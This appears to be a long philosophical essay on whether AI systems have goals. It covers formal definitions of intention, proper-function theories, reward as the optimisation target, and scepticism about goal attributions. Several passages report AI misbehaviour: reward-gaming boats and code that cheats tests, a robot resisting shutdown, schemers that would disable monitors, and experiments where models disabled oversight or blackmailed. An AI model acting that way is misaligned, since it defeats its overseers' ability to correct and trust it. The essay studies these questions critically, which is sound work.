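A state that guided behaviour in one conversation but had no effect in the next would hardly be a goal in the ordinary sense. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models represent the world, but they consider it an open question whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, since a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour.

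However, some evidence suggests that models do represent goals. One study traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote verse, and found that representations of rhyming words were active before the model wrote the lines leading up to them. The model then chose words that would reach the rhyme. This is quite close to a represented goal, though it lasts only a line. Coding agents sustain longer efforts, dividing a task into parts, writing and testing code across many files, and trying again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this hard to dismiss, but they also note that users set the agents' goals, that each session typically starts from a blank slate, and that training, instructions and the user's prompt may all conflict, with no clear order of priority.

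Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own goals, so that the one playing chess does not care about the poem another wrote the day before. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. A model that agrees with a socialist in the morning and a libertarian in the afternoon would then be pursuing the same goal both times, though it would be insincere at least once. Evidence from inside the model should help researchers decide between the replies, because if the second is right, the same internal state should explain both answers. This is one reason to agree with them that the question is easier for people who accept representations as evidence than for those who rely on behaviour alone.

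### A formal definition of intention

Even with a complete log, we would need a rule for distinguishing the outcomes a system was aiming at from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives one. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

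The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision, some are matters of chance, and some are utilities, numbers that say how well things go for the agent. A policy π intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′, among those the agent could have followed, for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU(Y_π|W)]

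The left side is the total utility the agent expects from π, the policy it chose. E_π is the average over chance when the agent follows π, and ΣU is the sum of its utilities. The right side is the total utility it would expect from π′ if some outcomes were guaranteed. Y is the set of variables whose outcomes are guaranteed, and it must include the outcome in question. For each variable in Y, W lists the circumstances in which the guarantee applies. For the outcome in question, these must include the actual circumstances. Y_π|W means that in the listed circumstances, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π. Finally, no smaller choice of either Y or W can satisfy the inequality.

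In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the garage is worth $30,000 to him and the insurance pays $50,000, so burning it gains him $20,000 and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the payment were guaranteed either way, leaving the garage alone would gain him $50,000, which is more than $20,000, so the inequality holds and Bob intended to collect the insurance. If the car's destruction were guaranteed instead, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, so the inequality fails. Guaranteeing both outcomes satisfies the inequality only because the payment is one of them, so the rule about the smallest set excludes the car. W makes no difference here because chance plays no part. It matters when an outcome would sometimes have happened anyway, as when a video app tries to keep a user watching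 and he falls asleep with it on.

The same calculation can separate the chatbot's two motives. Suppose a careful answer takes 3 units of effort and brings both help and a high rating, while a lazy answer takes no effort and brings neither. If the model values help at 1 and the rating at 5, a careful answer is worth 1 + 5 − 3 = 3. If it were guaranteed the rating either way, a lazy answer would be worth 5, so it would switch, which shows that it intended the rating. If help were guaranteed instead, a lazy answer would be worth only 1, so it would still answer carefully, and helping was a side effect. If we swap the two values, the model gives the same answer in order to help. If it values both at 5, a careful answer is worth 7. Guaranteeing only one outcome makes a lazy answer worth 5, but guaranteeing both makes it worth 10, so the model intended both. An engineer who deleted either one of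 this last model's motives would see no change in its answer, and might wrongly conclude that the motive had played no part.

The definition assumes that the agent has a causal model of its situation and utilities by which to compare its options. Intention depends on the agent's own model, so a man who runs over a pedestrian without knowing that it is the uncle he plans to murder has not killed his uncle intentionally. Because an AI system's causal model is hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system departs from its usual policy only for a strict gain and is "robustly optimal", meaning that it would choose a policy with the highest expected utility after any change to its environment. People rarely meet this standard,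 and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models do.

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version of the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it advised taking the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get him help. The test worked less well in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The two answers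 alone cannot show which explanation is right, but it might help to know whether the model represented the text as bomb-making instructions while translating it.

### What an engineer can do with a harmful goal

On this view, a harmful goal can explain behaviour as well as any other goal, and finding where the model represents it has a practical use beyond prediction. Someone who works out that a chatbot is trying to get pensioners' savings can warn the pensioners. An engineer who finds the internal state that represents this goal, and shows by intervening on it that it drives the chatbot's behaviour, also knows where to try to change the goal.

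The engineer has to be sure that they have found the goal and not just the concept. A chatbot that protects pensioners also needs to represent people taking pensioners' savings, because otherwise it could not warn them. Deleting that representation might stop a swindling chatbot, but it would also leave an honest one unable to recognise a swindle. The edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also gives reason for caution, because a change that works for one wording may fail for another. Chalmers adds that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging.

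It also matters whether the system wants something for its own sake or as a means. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. By their definition, the robot intends to stay on, and that intention would look like an alarming goal in any log. But if an engineer removed only that goal, the robot would still want to fetch the coffee and could work out again that it has to stay on to do so.

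## The view that training history settles what the goal is

One can also look for a system's goal in its training history, by asking why it came to behave as it does. Prediction and internal representation, by contrast, both concern the system as it is now. If the boat circles the lagoon because hitting targets earned points in training, then on this view its goal is to hit the targets.

The idea comes from the philosophy of biology. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls an effect like pumping a "proper function" (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989). Roughly, a thing has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and it exists because they did F. A thing also has the proper function F if it comes from a device that has that function and normally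 performs it by making things of that kind. Millikan meant the definition to cover learned behaviour, words and tools as well as organs.

If a thing's function is defined by its history, it can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a defective tin opener may never open a tin, but the heart is still for pumping and the opener is still for opening tins. Millikan argues that definitions based on what a thing can do now handle such cases badly.

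"Malfunction" is only a descriptive term here, not a criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), defenders of these theories agree that a thing's function alone doesn't imply anything about what ought to happen. So a chatbot whose makers trained it to swindle pensioners is functioning properly when it swindles them.

Millikan also accepts the strange consequence that if scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact double of you, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have the wrong history. She compares that heart to fool's gold, which has the signs of gold but isn't gold. In her view, complicated things that seem to have a purpose in fact always have the right sort of history, so in practice we can safely rely on such signs.

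### From birds to neural networks

Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to learning within one lifetime. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to seek them out. Some state of its visual system already correlated with red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because of this correlation. According to the philosopher Stephen Stich, Dretske concluded that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating red pellets and becomes a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". This explains how a state can cause behavior because of what it represents. Dretske counted the bird's pecking as an action because a thought controls it.

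Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that a system can meet Dretske's conditions without pursuing any goal. AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying images, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gave every category a probability, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network. Certain patterns of activity came to occur when the network was shown pandas, and because of this correlation they came to cause the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks that, like a heart, it has a function and no goal.

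AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, and its answers had no effect on what it saw next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward instead of the right answer, and its action helps determine its next situation. It may have to give up an immediate reward to reach a situation where it can get more.

Butlin's main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it shifts this estimate in the direction of

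R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a boat that learns this way can either hit a nearby target for 1 point or enter a channel, which earns nothing but leads to a lagoon where the next action earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. When the boat first scores in the lagoon, the error is 10, so its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it enters the channel, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for entering the channel rises to 2.25. This is more than the nearby target is worth, even though entering the channel earns no points itself.

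Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, because the system produces an output for the sake of its consequences. He proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, only if it learned to choose its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. A robot programmed with the best route through a maze is not an agent, because it acts instrumentally but did not learn to. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent either, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next.

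Engineers could record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to mimic it. The two would play identically, but on Butlin's account only DQN would have a goal, because the value of entering the channel shaped its learning directly, whereas the mimic learned only that "enter the channel" was the correct answer. This difference doesn't matter for predicting the next game, but it would matter if training continued after someone moved the lagoon's targets. DQN could learn a new route from the score, while the mimic would need new answers to copy.

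Butlin applies the same test to language models. Pre-training does not make them agents, because a model's guess at the next word has no effect on the text it sees next. But some models then go through reinforcement learning. When the reward depends on a whole answer or a long task, each word or action changes what the model has to deal with next, so this training seems to meet Butlin's requirement.

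The boundary between the two kinds of learning is open to dispute. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) argues that supervised learning underlies both language models and game-playing agents, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate feedback. But Rothschild counts any learning driven by evaluative feedback as supervised, which would include learning from rewards. Butlin could accept this and still ask whether the feedback reflects the consequences of a system's outputs.

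### Working properly with the wrong reward

OpenAI's boat is an easy case for this view. Its way of steering persisted through training because steering that way hit targets, so when the boat circles, it is doing what it was trained to do. The reward was misspecified, which explains why nobody wanted the result, but that is no reason to say the boat malfunctioned.

Millikan's second condition complicates this, because it might also give the boat the function of racing. She holds that an intention's function is to bring about what is intended, and OpenAI's researchers intended to make a boat that raced. The boat would then fail at the function it got from them but succeed at the one it got from reinforcement. The researchers' intention explains why they were disappointed, but reinforcement is more useful for explaining why the boat turns left at a particular moment, because it produced that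 turn.

### The frog and the keys

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the brain state that triggers the snap represents. Suppose, as Jerry Fodor did for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Then snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of soot has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

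The agent that learned to collect keys raises the same problem. In training, collecting keys led to opening boxes, which led to reward. Training can be described as favouring either getting keys or opening boxes, and even the whole history of rewards does not show which description is right. When the agent later collects keys that it cannot use, it is succeeding at its goal under the first description and failing under the second.

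The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers to what the frog's state represents. Millikan's answer is "frog food", because that is what had to be there for the snap to feed the frog. Karen Neander argues that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value and so evolution cannot have selected them for responding to it. Nicholas Agar combines these answers into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez favours the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which gives something like "fly".

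Neander's answer is less helpful in the keys example. A frog cannot see nutrition, but an agent that has to find a box and open it must respond to boxes as well as keys. Millikan's answer would presumably be that the goal is boxes, since collecting keys led to reward only when there was a box to open.

But a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski suggests why a goal assigned by training history could be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them see red. They enjoy the sight, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this helps them escape snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the creatures' inner state represents the absence of snorf rather than red. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag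 among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. An agent that hoards useless keys is in much the same position. Boxes explain how it came to collect keys, just as snorf explain why kimu climb hills, but the locations of the keys and the flag are a better guide to where each will go next.

David Papineau's theory applies more directly to goals, because it starts with desires. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing. This also leaves a choice among effects, since a desire for food leads to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, then to better chances of reproduction. Papineau picks the most immediate effect that a functional analysis of the creature treats as a basic component. For the agent, that might well be getting keys, although critics doubt that his rule always yields a single answer.

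Other philosophers accept the indeterminacy. Dennett thinks it does no harm in cases like the frog's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a recent argument that it resembles ordinary vagueness and need not spread to human beliefs and desires. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, by contrast, says the problem played a leading role in persuading people that the whole project might be doomed. The indeterminacy may be tolerable for a frog, but it is harder to accept for an AI system if one of the goals that fit its training history would be dangerous in use.

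### Whether reward becomes the aim

Butlin explains a reinforcement learner's actions by their contribution to greater reward, which could suggest that reward itself is the system's goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) classes a related assumption in the field, the "reward hypothesis", as a dogma. The hypothesis is that all goals can be well thought of as maximising a reward signal.

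Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against inferring a system's motives from its training in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). *Making the “stance” explicit* restates his point in Dennett's terms. From the design stance, training favours policies that earn high reward, but it does not follow that the system, viewed from the intentional stance, has reward as its goal or has any goal at all.

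The mathematics of a simple training method shows why. After the system takes action a in situation s, the method changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. R determines how far θ moves, but the network need not receive R as an input or represent it. If the boat was steering by the sight of targets when it earned points, the update strengthens that way of steering. Similarly, evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, yet many people use contraception.

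Someone could test this by adding a switch that let the boat raise its score without hitting any targets. The boat would use the switch if it understood it and wanted reward, but would have no reason to if it wanted to hit targets.

Much of the historical view is compatible with Turner's objection. Biologists say hearts are for pumping blood, although hearts persisted because pumping helped animals to reproduce. One can likewise say the boat's steering is for hitting targets, with reward playing the part that reproduction plays in evolution. Butlin also says his account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. It would be a mistake to infer from a goal in his sense that the system will seize control of its own reward.

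Some systems do use expected reward to choose their actions. Butlin describes the R-Max method, which keeps tables of where each action leads and how much reward to expect there, then looks several steps ahead and picks the sequence with the most expected reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, suggests that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment may act for reasons.

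Language models are a less clear case, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a model that understands helpfulness and honesty early in its development is more likely to end up with motives built from those concepts. The same could be true of reward. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it.

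### Predicting motives from what training selects for

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's "behavioural selection model" uses training history to work out which motives a system is likely to have. It identifies which "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choices, would survive training because of the behaviour they cause. A pattern that leads to high reward is more likely to remain when people use the system.

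*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that could do well in training. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or to survive training, for its own sake. "Schemers" have some other long-term goal and aim to survive training so they can achieve it later. "Kludges" are collections of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, and argues that this makes other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible too.

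A kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer, each performing at its best, would behave identically in training. Suppose a coding model passes its tests by cheating. Once in use, a kludge would probably go on cheating in familiar ways, while a fitness-seeker might find new ways to get a high score. A schemer might write excellent code until it had a chance to disable the systems that monitor it. The history of rewards therefore narrows down the possible motives but doesn't determine which one a system has. The behavioral selection model also leaves out some influences on motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that an AI's own reflection might be the dominant cause of its motives, and expects motives to keep changing after training as systems learn from and communicate with one another.

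Schemers pose a problem for the view that a system's training history constitutes its goal. Almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to do well in training, so training might preserve a wish for power even if the system had never gained any. Gaining power would then not help explain why the wish survived, so by Millikan's first condition it could not be the wish's function. An observer who looked only at the rewards would conclude that the system wanted whatever had earned them.

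Millikan's second condition may solve this problem. People form desires that no ancestor had, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, and Millikan can say that these desires get their function from the general capacity that produced them. If training gave a model a general capacity to form goals and carry them out, a new goal could get its function in the same way. But the training history would then explain only how the model came to have goals of its own. An engineer would have to look inside the model or watch what it did to find out which goals it had.

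## The view that talk of goals misleads

A sceptic would tell that engineer to stop looking for goals. On this view, a good explanation of what a trained system did describes its training, mechanism and circumstances, and adding a goal makes the explanation worse. Few people hold this view without qualification, and some of the best arguments for it come from writers who think that goals often do explain behaviour.

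### One mechanism or many

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees. We could say that it wants the room at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will keep it there. We could also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second description mentions no goal and covers everything the first does, so Bennett concludes that the first is false.

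His "unity condition" generalizes this. A system has a goal G only if some set of its responses meets two requirements. First, a single explanation in terms of the goal must cover them all, so that the system did each thing because it thought this was the way to get G. Second, no single mechanical generalization, meaning a rule that links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, may cover them all. A chameleon catching flies seems to be after food, but if one simple rule connects the fly's position to the direction of the tongue, most people would feel that there was less to the behavior than they had thought. An animal that finds rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and runs, digs or keeps still as needed, follows no such rule. Its responses have only one thing in common, which is that each seemed likely to get it a rabbit.

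Vending machines fail an easier test, which is whether a system ever does something because it believes this will get it what it wants. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that sells a Coke for a dime or two nickels. He compared its state after the first nickel to a desire for another. Bennett objects that the machine in that state never does anything because it "thinks" this will bring it a nickel.

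Suppose a chatbot refuses to help people make bombs. If it refuses whenever the word "bomb" appears, even in a question about bath bombs, then the word explains the refusals and "it wants to prevent harm" is false. If it refuses in twenty languages, turns down requests that never name a weapon, and answers questions about bath bombs, no simple pattern of words covers what it does. The same network computes every word the chatbot writes, so a sceptic who cites that one mechanism hasn't distinguished the refusals from the rest of its output. Bennett expects anything with a goal to contain a great many mechanisms, and he sees no reason why they shouldn't share most of their parts.

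He also requires that the mechanisms did not come together by chance. For example, Joe might hate about forty cities, each for a different reason, and these might happen to be the only cities he knows that have a ward system. "He hates cities with wards" would fit all forty, but it would give us no reason to expect him to hate the next city with wards that he learns about. Evolution rules out this kind of coincidence in animals, because the mechanisms survived by helping the animals get G. A capacity to learn can also rule it out, and training plausibly does so for a neural network.

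Sceptics can therefore use the condition to argue against attributing particular goals, and it is hardest to meet for goals that involve other minds. When a monkey gives a leopard cry, it may want the others to believe that there is a leopard, or only want them to climb a tree. Bennett would credit it with the simpler aim unless its cries form a pattern that only the more sophisticated aim fits, and he doubts that any nonhuman animal will ever meet this standard. Someone who says that a chatbot is trying to deceive its users should likewise have to rule out a simpler aim, such as giving the kind of answer that people approve of.

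### How readily people see purposes

People may also like explanations that cite goals whether or not the explanations are true. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. Each showed a blue car doing something like waiting at a crossing or braking for a ball in the road. In a first study, 54 people each watched seven animations, described what the car did, and explained it in three ways: why it acted as it did to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Half of them read that the car was self-driving. In a second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations, but not the descriptions.

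Even among the plain descriptions, 138 of 361 contained words that suggest a purpose. The raters preferred explanations they thought were about the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this perception predicted their ratings of quality and trustworthiness better than any other feature the researchers measured. Whether the writer thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference.

This supports the sceptic less than it appears to. The researchers told the writers where the car was heading, which invites talk of goals. They also counted phrases like "wait to" and "need to" as signs of purpose, and "wait to" was by far the most common. The questions about quality called the car self-driving throughout, so the second study did not compare how raters think about machines with how they think about human drivers. Explanations of what influenced the car also did just as well as explanations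 of its goal. In the researchers' statistical model, they scored 0.10 and 0.09 higher, respectively, than the "what would have changed it" explanations, both small advantages.

The study also does not show that talk of goals misled anyone, since the cars did have destinations. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether the explanations people liked would help them predict a car's behaviour. If not, the fact that people liked them is a reason for caution, because an explanation could satisfy people and be wrong.

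They do mention that such explanations could mislead. After a crash, a company could describe its car as if it had made a human choice, and so draw attention away from the people who designed it.

### Whose goal it is

With a chatbot, it is also unclear who has the goal. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object, answers questions about it and finally names it. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same answers, because it never settled on one and was playing the part of someone who had. On this view, if a chatbot begs a user not to switch it off, the wish to survive belongs to the character,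 and the model is producing what such a character would say.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tries to be as generous to the models as he can and adopts Dennett's predictive view of beliefs and desires. He still concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. If he is right, a chatbot that seems to console one user and threaten another does not have a separate goal in each case.

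An actor playing Macbeth does not want to be king of Scotland, but we can predict his next line much better from Macbeth's ambition than from his own wish to give a good performance. On the predictive view, then, the character's goal can still explain a great deal. The actor knows not to stab anyone, whereas a chatbot with access to a bank account might actually carry out its character's plans. Shanahan and his colleagues accept that role play can do real harm, but their account changes where we should look for the cause. If the wish to survive belongs to a character, we should look for what made the model play that character, which may be a few sentences in the prompt.

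### Chimpanzees and scheming

*Role Play* gives researchers a reason to be careful about what they infer from a model's words, and psychologists had to learn similar caution with apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

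Those attempts seemed to go very well at first. A chimp called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. A gorilla called Koko learned over a thousand. But the researchers had raised some of these animals almost as their own children, and they tended to note down the most impressive feats without asking how often such feats would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and began "Give orange me give eat orange". Terrace suggested a more mundane explanation, that the apes had learned to keep producing signs until they got what they wanted.

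Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that research on scheming has relied too much on anecdotes, used too few control conditions and been too vague about what counts as scheming. In one experiment they review, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it at all costs because nothing else mattered. The models then came across information suggesting that their developers wanted something else. They sometimes took unethical steps, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, to achieve their assigned goal. The researchers called this scheming, but a more ordinary explanation is that the models were following their instructions too thoroughly.

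Summerfield and colleagues allow that AI systems might scheme, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. They say the studies published by mid-2025 were not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. Their criticism also doesn't count against explaining behavior by goals in general. Terrace's boring hypothesis still attributed a goal to Nim, but a humbler one, which was to get the orange rather than to tell people things.

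A sceptic can still argue that harmful goals make this kind of mistake more likely. Summerfield and colleagues note that the media often report this research in lurid terms. "The AI disabled its oversight because it wanted to escape control" makes a better headline than "the AI disabled its oversight after researchers told it that nothing else mattered". Experiments in which models blackmailed someone or overrode a shutdown command could be reported in the same way. Once people have heard about the alarming motive, they may stop asking about the prompt, the reward or the missing control condition. A harmless goal, such as tidy prose for a spell checker, is less likely to have this effect because it attracts less attention.

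This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Gyevnar and colleagues showed people only fairly sensible driving, so we can't tell from their results whether people cling more firmly to the idea of a sinister purpose than an innocent one. Dull explanations can also be convenient for those responsible. A company whose chatbot has cheated pensioners might welcome an explanation that blames only the prompt.

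### Whether anything is there to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a fact about a system's goals for better experiments to find. Researchers have proposed measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal by assuming that it does and checking how well this predicts its choices. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system, not any objective property of the system.

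Their examples are about a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random behaves optimally. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse could count as a very successful collector of black holes, depending on how we set up the model. They accept that technical changes could deal with cases like these.

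Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not be satisfied with legal ownership of the cheese. We can always add another condition and get a slightly different goal, and they see no general way to tell which of these goals the mouse has. Looking inside the mouse might not tell us, because it could find cheese by searching for something yellow.

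Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals from the weights of neural networks, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting artificial data points into two groups. They then trained other classifiers to predict a network's task from its weights, but these did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because so many different settings of the weights can achieve the same thing.

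This conclusion seems too strong for such a small experiment. Sorting data points is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here, and on Butlin's account it would not be one. The classifiers also used only the networks' weights. The probes that found the board in Othello-GPT used its activations, and two networks with very different weights might still have recognisably similar activations when performing the same task.

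The point about detail is harder to answer, but it applies equally to people. If a woman goes to the kitchen for cheese, we don't know whether she would accept legal ownership of some instead, and she may never have thought about it. "She wanted cheese" still explains why she opened the fridge and not the oven. An explanation only has to rule out the alternatives we care about. Rajcic and Søgaard don't think measuring goal-directedness is misguided, but they want researchers to be open about their assumptions and to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations.

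### What the sceptic has to explain instead

Anyone who stops using beliefs, desires and intentions to explain what language models do needs another explanation. One suggestion is that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald partly defend this idea, arguing that even a completely new sentence can get its meaning from the human text on which the model was trained.

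New names are more of a problem. GPT-4 chose a real historical figure, made up a name for him and told his story. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. When a person makes up a name, we usually say it refers to someone because the person intended it to. The same explanation works for GPT-4 if it has intentions.

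If it doesn't, the name must get its reference in some other way. The reference might come from the intentions of the user who wrote the prompt, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process happened to produce the same prompt. It might instead come from how readers understand the text. But if a species of frog evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain" on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, and the frog would still not be speaking English. A sceptic can still say that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply.

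They argue more broadly that a good explanation should be accurate and let us easily make predictions in a wide range of circumstances. "The apple fell because it wanted to" fails because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. They say that explaining the early chatbot ELIZA by its beliefs also works badly, since treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. But if we tell a modern language model that Lu is a professor of French history and assume it believes this, we can easily predict that it will say Lu reads French and holds office hours. A full account of the model's training and weights would also be correct, but nobody could use it to make this prediction.

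Frankish tried something similar with ChatGPT, asking where the novelist Balzac got married. It said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. If we know only that its designers built it to hold conversations, we can predict that it will give some suitable answer. To predict "no", we have to treat it as understanding the question and having a belief about Balzac. Frankish points out that with a model trained in a language we didn't know, we could predict only that its answers would be appropriate.

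These replies support attributing beliefs to chatbots more strongly than they support attributing goals. ChatGPT needed no goal beyond answering the question to say that Balzac was not in Rome, and GPT-4's intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" need not have lasted beyond the conversation. Someone could accept all this and still doubt that any chatbot has a lasting wish to avoid replacement.

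The sceptic can also accept that talk of goals is useful but call it a mere heuristic. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that usefulness is evidence of truth. We believe in gravity because it explains so much, and if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, that is evidence that it is one. Dennett, by contrast, holds that being predictable in this way is what makes something an agent. List compares explanatory success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. His view therefore allows that an explanation could work well and still be wrong.

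Like Dennett, List thinks that an account of a system's algorithms and an account of its goals can both be true. To decide which one gives the cause of an action, he asks whether the action would still have happened without the supposed cause, and whether that cause would also have produced it in similar circumstances. His intention to vote "yes" in a committee counts as the cause of his raising his arm, because he would not have raised it without that intention and would have raised it in similar circumstances with it. The exact state of his brain does not count, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had been in a slightly different state.

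By this test, a system's goals can sometimes explain what it did better than its algorithms can, but each proposed goal has to pass separately. The explanation "It wanted to escape control" might well fail for the model that disabled its oversight. If the model stopped disabling its oversight when researchers left out the instruction to pursue its goal at all costs, a standing wish to escape control probably did not make the difference.

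## Whether a bad goal makes for a worse explanation

A goal can pass List's test and still be a terrible one. Historians are used to such goals, since many of the people they write about did foolish or wicked things on purpose. In the 1950s and 1960s, the philosophers William Dray and Carl Hempel disagreed about how to explain such acts. Dray thought that we explain an act by showing that it made sense to the person who did it. Hempel replied that showing this can't explain why the person did it.

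### Making sense of a mistake

In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), Dray borrows an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who asked why Louis XIV of France made the greatest mistake of his life by ending his military pressure on Holland in the summer of 1688. William of Orange then invaded England. Trevelyan answered that Louis was annoyed with James II, the English king, for refusing his help, but had also calculated that an invasion would start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure.

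According to Dray, this explains the withdrawal by reconstructing Louis's calculation. It shows that withdrawing was "the thing to have done" given Louis's reasons, and not merely what kings tend to do in such situations. Louis need not have gone through the steps of this calculation, as long as he would have done so if he had had time, or if someone had later asked him to explain himself.

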